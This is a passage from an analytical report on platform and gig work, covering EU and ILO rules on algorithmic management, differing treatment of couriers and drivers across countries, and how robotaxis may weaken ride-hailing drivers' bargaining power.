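The new laws vary in ambition. Slovakia's law requires platforms to tell the labour inspectorate how many workers they have and what hours and incomes those workers have, according to Teraz.sk's *Digitálne platformy čakajú prísne pravidlá, prezident podpísal zákon* (2026). Savickas's *Should algorithms dictate the price for gig workers?* (2026) reported that Lithuania's government was split in June over whether a person or software should set the price of a ride or delivery. The chair of the Lithuanian parliament's human rights committee said the law went slightly beyond the EU minimum, while the first deputy speaker conceded that it might not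 do everything originally planned.

Estonia's law requires platforms to explain how automated decisions affect workers and makes those decisions easier to challenge, according to Деловые ведомости's *Работа через приложения по-новому* (2026). But Bolt and the delivery company Wolt did not expect serious changes when the bill appeared, the newspaper reported in *Новые требования к платформам не пугают Bolt и Wolt* (2026). They may already have met many of the requirements, or expected their couriers to remain self-employed.

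France's delay may be the longest. Its labour minister, Jean-Pierre Farandou, said in September that he hoped there would at least be a bill before the parliamentary session ended in February, ahead of the presidential election in April 2027. A survey of about 1,000 platform workers in Paris and Bordeaux, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, found that respondents earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. Stawiska also reports union warnings that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws, although the directive bars them from using it to justify reducing protection.

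### What happens to late countries

In response to the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Its next step would be a letter of formal notice, which normally gives a government two months to reply. If the government still does not comply, the Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice and ask for a fine.

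Enforcement is slow. Since 2018, the Commission has taken about a year and a half on average to deal with late directives before any case reaches the court, according to Thoughts of a European. In March 2025, the court fined Germany €34 million over a whistleblower directive due to be implemented by December 2021. Such fines may matter less to governments than the money they are already losing. The Commission has estimated that wrongly classified platform workers cost public budgets across the EU up to €4 billion a year in unpaid taxes and contributions.

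Until a late country implements the directive, its workers cannot enforce it against a platform. EU case law lets people rely on an unimplemented directive against the state, but not against a private company. A French court should interpret existing law in line with the directive where it can, but it cannot override a statute that clearly conflicts with the directive. A courier could sue the French state for damages, but this might take years and would not reopen the courier's account.

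### ILO Convention 193

The ILO's treaty, adopted on 12 June 2026, covers drivers and couriers as well as people who label data or moderate content online. It also covers informal work. Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigned for strong rules, reports that workers have some rights whatever their legal status, including the rights to organise, bargain collectively and work in a safe environment. Governments must also take steps to classify workers correctly, based mainly on how the workers do their jobs and how the platform pays them.

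Employees must receive at least any applicable minimum wage, not counting tips. For everyone else, governments only have to consider whether a minimum should apply. This difference gives platforms a reason to keep workers self-employed, much as older labour laws did.

The ILO convention requires companies to tell workers about software that monitors them or makes decisions about their work. Workers can ask for a written explanation and a review, with "appropriate human involvement", of decisions such as withholding pay or closing an account. Software could therefore still close a worker's account, with a person involved only after the worker complains. The EU directive is stricter because it requires a person to make the decision to close an account.

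The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. Delegates cast these votes, and each country has two for its government and one each for its employers and workers. The governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against, and those of Britain, Argentina, Bangladesh, Chile and Libya were among those that abstained. During the negotiations, employers' representatives and a few governments had argued for more flexible and less detailed rules. New Zealand's vote is consistent with its attempt at home to make it easier for companies to classify people as contractors.

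The small number of votes against suggests that many employers' delegates accepted the final text. They may have changed their minds or won enough concessions. Negotiators also ran out of time to finish a recommendation with more detailed guidance, so governments have more freedom to decide what terms such as "appropriate human involvement" mean.

The convention binds only countries that ratify it. ILO conventions normally take effect a year after the second ratification, so this one could hardly bind anyone before the middle of 2027. In December 2026, Simet and Bacciarelli were still calling on governments to ratify it. All ILO members, including those that voted against a new convention, have to put it before their legislatures, but they don't have to ratify it. The United States has ratified only 14 ILO conventions.

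### Plans for other workplaces

The directive gives a warehouse employee no rights when software cancels their shift. In December 2025, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for all workplaces. The Commission had begun consulting unions and employers that month on a Quality Jobs Act that could include such rules, with a proposal planned for the end of 2026. Any law would then need to be negotiated in the same way as the platform directive, which took almost five years from its proposal to the deadline for member states to put it into national law.

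National governments could move faster by extending the platform rules to other employers when they implement the directive. Germany had no such plans in May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). The Commission has until December 2029 to review the directive and propose any changes.

### How well the influence claim holds up

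The directive is evidence against the strong version of the influence claim, that companies can turn their gains into control of the law. Platforms had money, access to politicians and years in which to act, yet almost every EU government voted for a presumption of employment and a ban on automated dismissals. The ILO vote is also evidence against the claim, although it is easier for a government to support a treaty than to ratify one.

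A weaker version, in which companies delay rules and soften their wording, is harder to dismiss. Uber had been operating in London for 12 years by the time the EU adopted the directive, and most countries still had not implemented it two years later. But lateness is poor evidence of lobbying, because governments are often late. They missed 5,902 of 20,076 deadlines for directives between 2012 and 2023, or 29%, according to Thoughts of a European. A much higher share missed the deadline for this one, 23 of the 27 member states, or 85%. However, ride-hailing companies had little reason to obstruct electricity market rules, and 18 countries received letters in September 2026 for failing to fully implement those, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026).

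Estonia may provide the most informative evidence in the next few years. Its government helped block the directive in 2024 but then implemented it before almost any other member state, and Bolt, its largest platform, expected little to change. If Bolt's couriers can soon challenge a deactivation successfully and some win employee status, the company will have underestimated the law. If nothing changes for them, Estonia will have met the deadline without requiring much of the industry.

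## Differences between countries

Companies that use similar software in many countries treat their workers very differently from one country to another, which suggests that competition does not force all platforms to manage people in the same way. These differences may soon disappear, however, so the direction of change matters too.

### Uber in the United States, Germany and Sweden

In *Regulating Uber*, Thelen (2018) asks why three rich democracies responded so differently to Uber. She interviewed representatives of the groups involved and coded 631 newspaper articles, published up to June 2016, by the issues and actors they mentioned. She concludes that Uber raised a different main problem in each country and therefore faced different opponents.

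American cities and states dealt with Uber separately. This let the company play them off against one another, present local taxi firms as an unpopular monopoly, and enlist its passengers to lobby for it. When New York's mayor proposed limiting the number of Uber cars, Uber added a tab to its app that let passengers complain to the city. Disputes over whether drivers were employees went mainly to the courts, and Uber kept growing while the cases dragged on.

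German taxi companies had national associations, which acted before Uber had attracted many drivers or passengers. In April 2014, Uber was offering UberPop, a cheap service whose drivers had no commercial licence. A court issued a nationwide injunction that September, and a ruling in March 2015 effectively ended the service in Germany. The taxi industry appears in 58% of the German articles and unions in 4%. Thelen explains that the taxi companies stopped Uber before its treatment of drivers could become an issue.

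Sweden deregulated its taxis in 1990, so Uber could enter easily, and the main dispute was about tax. Uber paid drivers through the Netherlands, so the Swedish tax agency had no records of their income. Taxi companies, unions and tax officials could all argue that everyone should contribute to the welfare state. Drivers' employment status caused less conflict than in the United States, because Swedes receive most benefits whether or not they have an employer. Uber withdrew UberPop in 2016 but continued with licensed drivers.

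Technology cannot explain these outcomes, since Uber brought the same kind of app to all three countries. But Thelen studied who may sell rides, and a ban on unlicensed drivers reveals little about how the app manages licensed ones. The German outcome has also changed. Thelen wrote that Uber had basically given up on the German market, but German law changed how Uber did business without keeping it out. By 2025, Uber was using private hire companies there as subcontractors, and Uber Eats had entered with subcontracted couriers, according to Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates platforms.

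### Couriers with and without a collective agreement

In Norway, the food delivery company Foodora gave its couriers employment contracts. On 20 August 2019, 105 of them went on strike in Oslo. The number of strikers doubled and the strike spread to Trondheim before the company signed a collective agreement five weeks later. *Union win! Historic agreement for food delivery workers*, published by the ITF, a global federation of transport unions, calls the agreement the first between a global food delivery platform and a union. Full-time couriers gained €1,500 a year, a winter allowance, and compensation for using their own bikes, clothes and phones.

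Foodora signed a collective agreement with the Swedish Transport Workers' Union in February 2021. According to Eurofound's *Collective agreement between Foodora and Swedish Transport Workers' Union* (2024), the existing transport agreement did not cover bicycle and moped couriers, so the union negotiated a separate one for them.

The table compares Norway with Italy, where courts and prosecutors have intervened heavily, and with the lightly regulated parts of the United States.

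| | Foodora's employees in Norway | Glovo and Deliveroo in Italy | Delivery apps in much of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Employees | Mostly freelancers, though prosecutors want Glovo to employ them | Contractors |
| Hours | Full-time or part-time contracts | Deliveroo had dropped its statistics-based booking by the end of 2020 | Couriers usually choose when to log in |
| Refusing jobs | The employer can expect couriers to take orders during a shift | Freelancers may refuse | Allowed, but may cost a courier a bonus |
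| Pay | Hourly wage plus allowances | At Glovo, at least €14 an hour from accepting an order | An offer for each job, with a legal minimum in only a few places |
| Appeal | Employment law and the union | EU data protection law, which Glovo's subsidiary has broken | The company's own process |

Of the countries compared, the United States has the weakest protection. Fairwork (2023) found no evidence of a transparent system for deactivations at any of the 13 American platforms it rated, and none had recognised a workers' organisation. Contractors who act together can also be sued under antitrust law. Fairwork (2025) reports that a chatbot has replaced most human management of American drivers and couriers, who now use it to dispute their pay.

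Couriers employed in Norway have more security and a greater say at work, but probably less freedom to refuse orders, since their employer pays them by the hour. The Norwegian agreement also left the software in place. A report for the Nordic Council of Ministers (2024), which compares Foodora, Just Eat and Wolt in Norway and Denmark, still found the work physically demanding and mentally exhausting.

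Foodora used employees elsewhere, but in Austria it used freelancers, according to Eurofound. The same brand could therefore run a delivery app with either kind of worker.

The Norwegian model has come under pressure since the strike. *Shifting gears* (Jesnes, 2024) found that companies relying on self-employed couriers entered the market and expanded during the pandemic, and that the resulting changes in strategy reduced workers' power. Fafo's *Package delivery under pressure* notes that Foodora's agreement covers its employees but not freelancers. Jesnes's doctoral thesis, *Power relations in app-based food delivery in Norway*, suggests that an agreement for the whole sector and stronger enforcement could protect couriers.

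Norway has since introduced its own presumption of employment, according to Nordic Labour Journal's *EU directive gives Nordic platform workers new hope*.

### Fairwork's scores

Fairwork has rated platforms in 38 countries on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each of these five principles is worth two points, and a platform can earn the second only after the first. For example, the first point for pay requires a platform to show that workers receive at least the local minimum wage after costs, and the second requires a living wage.

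The researchers use public documents, evidence from companies and interviews with workers. In Germany in 2025 they interviewed 48 workers, all in Berlin, who had each spent at least three months on a platform. These interviews can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. A platform also scores zero if nobody can produce enough evidence that it meets the standards, so a secretive company can get the same score as one that treats workers badly.

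| Platform in Germany | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieferando | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Wolt | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uber | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The 2021 scores come from Brave New Europe's *Uber and FreeNow rated just 1 out of 10*. The 2026 zeros are inferred from Fairwork (2026), which found that only two other platforms met any standard. Wolt's working arrangements did change as its score fell. It had moved from employing its couriers to using a mix of employees and subcontracted workers, some of whom told Fairwork that they had no contract or paid sick leave.

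Lieferando's fall to zero is harder to interpret. In 2025, Fairwork considered only the couriers Lieferando employed directly, and it warned that a move to subcontractors could soon make the score outdated. Lieferando still had employees with legal employment rights in 2026, so a score of zero does not mean that they were treated like Wolt's subcontracted couriers. Fairwork has also refined its criteria, which makes a comparison with 2021 less exact.

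The grocery delivery company Flink employs its riders, and its Fairwork score rose from 3 in 2025 to what appears to be 7 in 2026, judging by the standards Fairwork says it met. This shows that a platform with employees can improve its terms while others in the same country cut theirs. But two of Flink's main rivals, Getir and Gorillas, had left Germany, so it may have faced less pressure than the restaurant delivery companies.

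Fairwork scores near zero are of little use for comparing countries. Fairwork reports that only two of ten platforms in Brazil scored at least one point, and Uber scored zero. Uber also scored zero in Germany, where it works through private hire companies. Its legal arrangements differ between the two countries although its score is the same, and the score does not show which country's drivers have more discretion.

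### China

Chinese delivery riders' terms have improved under government pressure, without independent unions. In September 2020, the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation into how delivery apps kept shortening the time they gave riders. A former station manager for Meituan, China's largest food delivery company, recalled that the limit for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018.

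In July 2021, regulators issued guidance telling platforms to relax delivery times, ensure riders earned at least the local minimum wage, and not base targets on the strictest results their algorithms could produce. That autumn, riders told Seow and Zhang (2021) that they still took the blame for delays and that complaining was useless. Meituan replied that it calculated each journey time in four ways, used the longest result and added a buffer. It also said that riders could contest unfair fines.

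Fines for lateness lasted several more years. In November 2024, the internet regulator began a crackdown on how platforms used algorithms to manage workers, according to Caixin Global's *Meituan to Provide Social Security Benefits for Delivery Riders* (2025). The next month, Meituan promised to replace the fines with a points system by the end of 2025. It had already done so for one group of riders in 80 cities, according to TechNode's *Meituan addresses rider conditions with pledge to end delivery time penalties* (2024).

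Meituan tested a system in which its more casual riders gain points for punctual deliveries and lose them for late ones (TMTPost's *Meituan to Fully Eliminate Overtime Penalties for Delivery Riders* (2025)). Its rival Ele.me was testing similar deductions by October 2025 (Wang's *Food delivery platforms to abolish late-delivery fines* (2025)). China Daily, a state newspaper, reported that penalties for late deliveries ended in early 2026 and quoted a rider who felt safer as a result. Riders have gained if a late order no longer costs them money. But if points affect bonuses or access to work, the software can still penalise lateness indirectly.

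Social insurance also improved. *Meituan expands subsidy to cover riders nationwide* (Cheng, 2025) reports that Meituan joined a pilot scheme for injury insurance in 2022 and extended a pension subsidy to riders nationwide in November 2025. JD.com, an online retailer that had recently entered food delivery, promised full social insurance for its full-time riders from March 2025. Sixth Tone's *Never Too Late* reports that the company was providing it to 150,000 of them later that year.

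Competition may have helped riders in China. Dao Insights' *Why did Meituan go viral for ditching late delivery fines for riders* says that JD.com's arrival pushed its rivals to treat riders better to attract them. The monopsony explanation predicts this when a new platform enters a market. The opposite happened in Norway, where the new entrants relied on cheaper self-employed labour.

None of this gave riders an independent voice. China permits only one national trade union federation, which the Communist Party leads. Meituan consulted riders about its points system and held an open day on "co-governing" its algorithm, but riders could not form their own union to bargain over it. The Leeds researchers' count of platform protests includes strikes in China, but riders there have no independent organisation that can turn a strike into an enforceable agreement.

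China is therefore evidence that a government can make a platform change its software, but not that workers can. If officials later decided that cheap, fast delivery mattered more than rest or safety, they could relax the pressure on companies, and riders would have little say.

### Just Eat Takeaway and its employed couriers

Just Eat Takeaway, which owns Lieferando, is the hardest test of whether a platform with employed couriers can survive competition. Its founder, Jitse Groen, once wrote that the gig economy "comes at the expense of society and workers themselves", according to UKTN's *Just Eat cuts 2000 jobs* (2023). The company has since reduced or abandoned its own courier workforce in one country after another.

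| Country | What the company did | Stated or reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2023 | Ended worker status for couriers in parts of six cities, at a cost of about 1,700 jobs | Efficiency, after demand fell |
| France | Decided to end large-scale delivery by its own couriers in Paris | The French market favoured independent couriers |
| Austria, 2025 | Replaced about 600 employees with freelancers | Rivals had lower labour costs |
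| Germany, from 2026 | Planned to cut about 2,000 courier jobs and use more subcontractors | Competition, and too few orders in some areas |
| Poland, 2026 | Dismissed 5,000 couriers | Apparently a labour reform |
| Switzerland, 2026 | Cut 193 of about 700 employed couriers and planned to use self-employed ones | A disadvantage against Uber Eats |

When the company made the British cuts, it said it would keep employed couriers in most of continental Europe, the Jersey Evening Post reported. Two years later it ended its employed couriers' contracts in Austria. In Belgium it moved couriers from temporary employment agencies to self-employment, according to the union official Poelmans in *Chronique d'une mort annoncée*.

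The German cuts equalled about a fifth of Lieferando's workforce there. Eurofound's *Lieferando dismisses 2000 couriers as it partially removes direct employment model* attributes them to competition from Uber Eats and Wolt, and says only 5% of orders would move to the new model at first. In *Direktanstellungsgebot gefährdet Versorgungsvielfalt und Arbeitsplätze*, Lieferando's head of government relations, Dietrich, says most of the company's couriers still work for a sister company. She argues that subcontractors are necessary where orders are few, because nobody can keep two couriers on duty from 8 a.m. to 11 p.m. for three or four deliveries.

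Wage costs support her explanation. At Germany's 2025 minimum wage of €12.82, those two couriers would cost €384.60 a day, or about €96 for each of four orders. A subcontractor that collected 60 orders from several platforms could cover the same wages at €6.41 an order. But a shortage of customers does not easily explain why, as Eurofound reports, the cuts fell particularly on Hamburg, Germany's second-largest city. Savings on labour seem a likelier reason there.

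Just Eat Takeaway was also shrinking. Its orders grew in September 2026 for the first time in 55 months, according to Nieuws.nl's *Thuisbezorgd-moeder Just Eat Takeaway groeit weer* (2026). When the investment company Prosus took control in December 2025, orders were falling by 9%. A fall in orders costs a company more when it pays couriers by the hour, so poor sales could have undermined the model even if customers accepted its cost. The return to growth does not show that dismissing couriers worked, because the company had also changed owners.

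### Whether stricter rules can last

The law affects how large a cost advantage companies can gain over rivals by treating workers as self-employed. *Just Eat kopiert illegales Uber-Modell* (Schauwecker, 2026), a Swiss union newspaper article, argues that Uber still relies on falsely self-employed workers despite rulings by Switzerland's highest court. It cites the cantons of Vaud and Geneva as proof that the country could do better. If this is right, Just Eat lost ground partly because the authorities did not make Uber follow the same rules.

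Spain eventually forced Glovo to employ its couriers, which reduced Glovo's advantage over Just Eat. By then, Just Eat had spent years under a collective agreement signed in the winter of 2021–2022. In July 2025, a Barcelona court dismissed Just Eat's unfair competition claim against Glovo, according to Eurofound's *All initiatives*. Companies that expect late enforcement and no compensation have little reason to comply early.

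Stricter law does not always preserve jobs, though. Euronews' *Wegen Arbeitsreform* (2026) links the 5,000 dismissals in Poland to a labour reform. Eurofound reports that a French court annulled Just Eat's redundancy plan because of an earlier agreement with its workers. Such an agreement can make dismissals harder without making the delivery service profitable.

German couriers are also losing some of their collective representation. Lieferando's workers had set up 20 local works councils, but in early 2026 the Federal Labour Court declared several of the council elections invalid. In The Left Berlin's *More bad news for Lieferando works councils* (2026), the couriers' general works council warns that the decision matters for other companies that manage staff mainly through digital systems.

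These cases support the competition claim only in part. Couriers who became freelancers lost security and collective rights, but they may have gained freedom over their hours. Hubacher (2026) reports in *Just Eat stellt aufs «Modell Uber» um* that not all of Just Eat's Swiss couriers saw the change as a disadvantage. Competition pushed the company to avoid the cost of employing couriers, which is different from pushing it to take decisions away from them. Subcontracting could do both, because a subcontractor may impose shifts while the platform keeps control of the app.

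Delivery software works with employees, freelancers and subcontracted workers in different countries, so technology alone does not determine how much control couriers have. This variation does not show that countries with stronger protection can keep it. In Norway and several of Just Eat's markets, companies have moved away from employing couriers, while Spain and China have moved towards more protection under heavy government pressure.

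Germany's states want a direct-employment rule for food delivery, similar to the one the country introduced for its meat industry in 2021. Lieferando opposes the idea and prefers licences for logistics companies. Austria has instead chosen to improve freelancers' terms. From 2026 they are entitled to at least four weeks' notice, and unions can negotiate collective agreements for them, according to Vienna.at. If one agreement covers Lieferando, Foodora and Wolt, none of them could undercut the others by refusing its terms.

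## Robotaxis and platforms that no longer need drivers

Strikes, shortages and resignations put pressure on a platform because it loses money when drivers don't work. A strike leaves passengers waiting, and a shortage like the one in 2021 forces companies to pay drivers bonuses. A company that could send driverless cars instead would lose much less.

Nearly all the evidence on platform work comes from companies that could not operate without drivers or couriers, so it is a poor guide to what workers could win from a company that does not need them. Employment law has a similar limit, because a minimum wage for each hour of driving does not help a driver who gets no trips. Robotaxis carry paying passengers without a driver, which makes it possible to start testing the dependence claim directly.

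### The most a platform would pay a driver

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a passenger pays $20 for a trip with a human driver, and the platform spends $5 on costs other than the driver, such as insurance and payment processing. The platform could pay the driver up to $15 without losing money. If the driver needs at least $6 to make the trip worthwhile, the two sides have $9 to bargain over.

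Suppose the platform can send a driverless car for $12. It will pay a driver at most $7, because $5 + $7 = $12. If the cost of a driverless trip falls to $9, the platform will pay at most $4, and a driver who needs $6 will leave.

| Cost of a driverless trip | Most the platform will pay a driver | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|
| No driverless cars available | $15 | $9 |
| $12 | $7 | $1 |
| $11 | $6 | $0 |
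| $9 | $4 | The driver leaves |

In this example, drivers lose most of their bargaining power while they still have work. Minimum pay rules also become riskier for them. With a legal minimum of $8, a trip with a driver would cost the platform at least $13. The driver would be better off without robotaxis, but the platform would switch to driverless cars as soon as they cost less than $13 a trip.

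The lower limits apply only when a robotaxi is available and passengers are as happy to take it as a car with a driver. On a busy Friday evening, when every robotaxi has a passenger, the platform could again pay a driver up to $15 for the next trip.

Robotaxis are not yet cheap enough to set drivers' pay in this way across whole cities. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has usually charged passengers more than Uber and Lyft, but a comparison described in The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* found the gap narrowing. Gridwise Analytics (2026) cites S&P Global projections that robotaxis probably need prices near $1 a mile to be profitable at scale, compared with about $3.25 for rides with human drivers. At $1 a mile, a five-mile trip would bring in $5, which in the example would cover the platform's other costs and leave nothing for a driver.

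### How far replacement has gone

Waymo has about 4,000 cars and provides more than 500,000 trips a week in 14 American cities, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026). Waymo was already providing 500,000 trips a week in May, when the Miami Herald reported that the company aimed to reach a million a week by the end of the year.

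Trouble on freeways is one reason for the slower growth. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three entered a construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It had offered these rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

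The first pause lasted from May until the end of July. Hubbard (2026) estimates in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's weekly rides in California fell from about 330,000 in April to 288,000 in July and August, then rose to a record 357,000 in September. Hubbard links the dip to the pause. If some of the passengers Waymo lost rode with human drivers instead, regulators can temporarily restore some of the demand for drivers.

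Waymo is still tiny compared with Uber, whose customers made 4.1 billion trips worldwide, including deliveries, in the third quarter of 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). That is roughly 310 million a week, so Waymo's weekly total is less than 0.2% of Uber's. But Waymo's share is much larger in some cities. By October 2025, more people in San Francisco were ordering Waymos than Lyfts with human drivers, according to KQED's *Waymo Continues To Increase Its Footprint In Los Angeles* (2025). In Los Angeles, however, a USC Schaeffer survey found that only 5% of residents had used a driverless ride service in the past year, compared with 28% who had used one with a driver.

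Uber wants to offer rides with and without human drivers, and has told investors it is building a "hybrid future". In November 2025, it expected to have driverless cars on its app in at least ten cities by the end of 2026, according to TheFly's *Uber sees AV deployments in at least 10 cities*. A year later it announced plans for more than 2,000 driverless cars by 2027, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). Lyft also works with Waymo, and it hopes to offer public rides in London in 2027 in cars from the Chinese company Baidu. EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026) reports that the London trials began in July with safety staff on board.

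These partnerships may not last. In Austin and Atlanta, passengers can get a Waymo only through Uber, but Waymo plans to end that arrangement in January 2028 and take bookings through its own app. Uber could then lose passengers to a company that never needed drivers. Drivers might keep their leverage over Uber while Uber's market share shrank.

Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had reached 30 cities worldwide by October 2026. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that the service's fully driverless orders in Shenzhen had grown by about 170% in a quarter and that its fleet in Dubai had doubled. The service has done less well in Wuhan, its best-known market. Baidu began charging for driverless rides there in 2022 and said in 2025 that each car was breaking even, but Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) notes that this covered only direct operating costs. In late March 2026, many of the cars stopped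 unexpectedly, and Baidu suspended paid rides across the city. Some areas later reopened, but in November the company was still running road tests before a staged return in one district. Chinese regulators also ordered companies to inspect their systems, which slowed expansion elsewhere.

Forecasts of when robotaxis will overtake human drivers differ by several years. KQED reported in October 2025 that driverless cars provided less than 1% of American trips, and that a Morningstar analyst expected them to provide about half of ride-hailing in the United States and Canada within ten years. S&P Global estimates that robotaxis may not overtake human drivers in the United States until about 2041. Under either forecast, platforms would still depend on drivers in many places for another decade.

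### Drivers' pay in cities with robotaxis

Gridwise has compared cities with robotaxis to the rest of the country three times. The first two comparisons suggest that robotaxis hurt drivers, but the newest is more mixed.

| Period | Cities with robotaxis | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to July 2025 | Hourly pay fell by 3.8% to 6.9% in four cities | Rose 1.0% in markets without robotaxis |
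| 2024 to 2025 | Trips per hour fell 5.32% across five cities, and hourly pay fell in three of them | Trips per hour fell 2.56% nationwide, and hourly pay rose about 2% |
| Second quarter of 2024 to second quarter of 2026 | Platforms' fee rate fell 17.6% across five cities | Rose 6.9% in the rest of the country |

Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, the newest comparison, shows the largest changes in San Francisco. The median rider still paid $16.95, but the median platform fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip. Drivers there earned 16% more per quarter. Across the five cities, bonuses rose from $0.50 to $1.43 a trip, while other incentives fell from $0.41 to $0.18.

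One explanation is that Uber and Lyft need drivers more when they compete with Waymo. If they cut pay and drivers left, passengers would wait longer and might switch to a robotaxi. Keeping fares level and taking a smaller fee would help them keep both passengers and drivers. This is consistent with the dependence claim, because a rival's robotaxis do not make Uber less dependent on its own drivers. Under that claim, drivers' terms would worsen only once Uber has enough driverless cars of its own.

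The differences between cities do not show why the fee rate fell. It fell by 46% in San Francisco but only 3% in Los Angeles, although Waymo competes with Uber through its own app in both cities. It fell by 18% in Austin and 29% in Atlanta, where Uber offers Waymo's cars. In January 2026, California also reduced the insurance it requires of ride-hailing companies, which may have lowered fees in San Francisco, but the same law applies in Los Angeles.

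Quarterly earnings can rise without any increase in hourly pay if drivers work longer hours, as some may have. An average of active drivers also leaves out people who have quit. In Los Angeles, drivers have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived, according to *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026).

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of robotaxis, as Gridwise acknowledges for the newest one. The cities Waymo chose first may differ from the rest of the country in ways that also affect pay. Hourly earnings for gig workers fell in 12 of 15 large American metropolitan areas in 2025 but rose in Atlanta, which has robotaxis, according to The Rideshare Guy. The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* describes some Austin drivers reporting income losses of 30% to 40%, at a time when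 Waymo had only about 100 cars there. At Waymo's current national average of about 125 trips per car per week, 100 cars would provide 12,500 trips a week, which seems too few to cause losses that large citywide.

Waymo's freeway pauses allow a cleaner test. If robotaxis reduce drivers' pay, earnings from freeway trips in the affected cities should have risen after May 2026 and fallen again after July, and earnings from short trips on city streets should have changed less. Researchers could check this with records from drivers who worked throughout that period.

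Drivers' pay will also depend on how platforms share out trips. In a working paper described by UCLA Anderson Review, Castro, Gao and Martin find that adding robotaxis to a fleet with human drivers need not harm the drivers and might even benefit them, depending on who gets the best fares. A platform that owned expensive robotaxis would want to keep them busy, so it might give them the steady daytime trips and leave drivers with trips at peak times. It might also have to offer drivers some of the better trips to stop them from leaving.

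Human drivers could stay in work for years because they cost companies less when idle. They bring their own cars and usually earn nothing while waiting, whereas a robotaxi company pays for its fleet all day. Waymo's cars carried no passenger for 47.9% of the miles they drove in California in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard. Maryland Smith Research's *Why Uber’s Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026) describes research that found platforms such as Uber more profitable and adaptable than robotaxi operators for now. Companies may therefore still need drivers partly because they don't have to pay contractors for waiting time.

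### The people behind driverless cars

Robotaxi companies still need people to help cars that get stuck, clean them, and repair them. Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, describes research suggesting that robotaxis shift work to other roles instead of eliminating it. Landymore (2026), in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*, reports that some former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymo's cars. A depot worker interviewed by Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, had found something worse than human faeces on a back seat.

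But these jobs probably replace only a fraction of the lost driving work. Hubbard reports that Waymo's remote staff helped its California cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times per 100 rides. If each case took five minutes, the total would be about 13,500 hours, or the work of 26 people employed full time for the quarter. If human drivers completed two trips an hour, they would have needed about 2 million hours to provide the same 4.08 million rides, or the work of roughly 3,900 full-time drivers. Waymo must employ far more than 26 remote staff because somebody has to be available at all hours, but it still needs far fewer people to help its cars than it would need to drive them. These figures leave out cleaners and mechanics.

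The few workers who remain may each have considerable leverage. Waymo's California cars needed remote help about 1,760 times a day, so a strike by remote staff could quickly leave cars stuck in traffic. Cleaners and mechanics share a depot, so they can organise more easily than drivers spread across a city. However, Waymo can base remote staff abroad and already has some in the Philippines. It also uses fleet management companies, so depot workers may face the same difficulty as subcontracted couriers, whose employer does not control the service they work for.

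Passengers may also need help that remote staff cannot give. GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) describes George Washington University research on what drivers do besides driving, and concludes that robotaxis may not replace all drivers soon. Someone who needs help getting into a car, for example, may keep choosing a human driver. This would preserve some jobs, but probably not enough for a drivers' strike to stop a city's transport.

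### Campaigns to keep a person in the vehicle

Unions have asked governments to require a trained human operator in each self-driving vehicle. Such a law would make companies need workers even if the cars could drive without them. In the earlier example, a $6 operator would raise the cost of a trip in the self-driving car from $9 to $15, compared with $11 for an ordinary trip with a driver who earned $6. The company would then have no financial reason to use the self-driving car.

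California's legislature passed such a requirement for heavy self-driving trucks in 2023, with strong support from the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that existing law gave regulators enough authority. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024.

Opponents of robotaxis have had more success in places where the cars have not yet arrived. In 2025, Boston councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) links to a report that the city was considering a clampdown. New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxis outside New York City, which taxi drivers' groups opposed. She withdrew the plan in February 2026 because it lacked support in the legislature. These cases provide little evidence about the dependence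 claim, since companies there still needed drivers.

In July 2026, ride-hailing drivers in Atlanta, where Waymo already operates, rallied against its expansion and circulated a petition calling for regulation, according to 95.5 WSB's *Rideshare drivers rally against Waymo expansion in metro Atlanta* (2026). The next month, a union representing Uber and Lyft drivers blamed Waymo for lower pay, according to Landymore's *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (2026). A petition is weaker than a strike, but a strike could backfire by sending passengers to Waymo.

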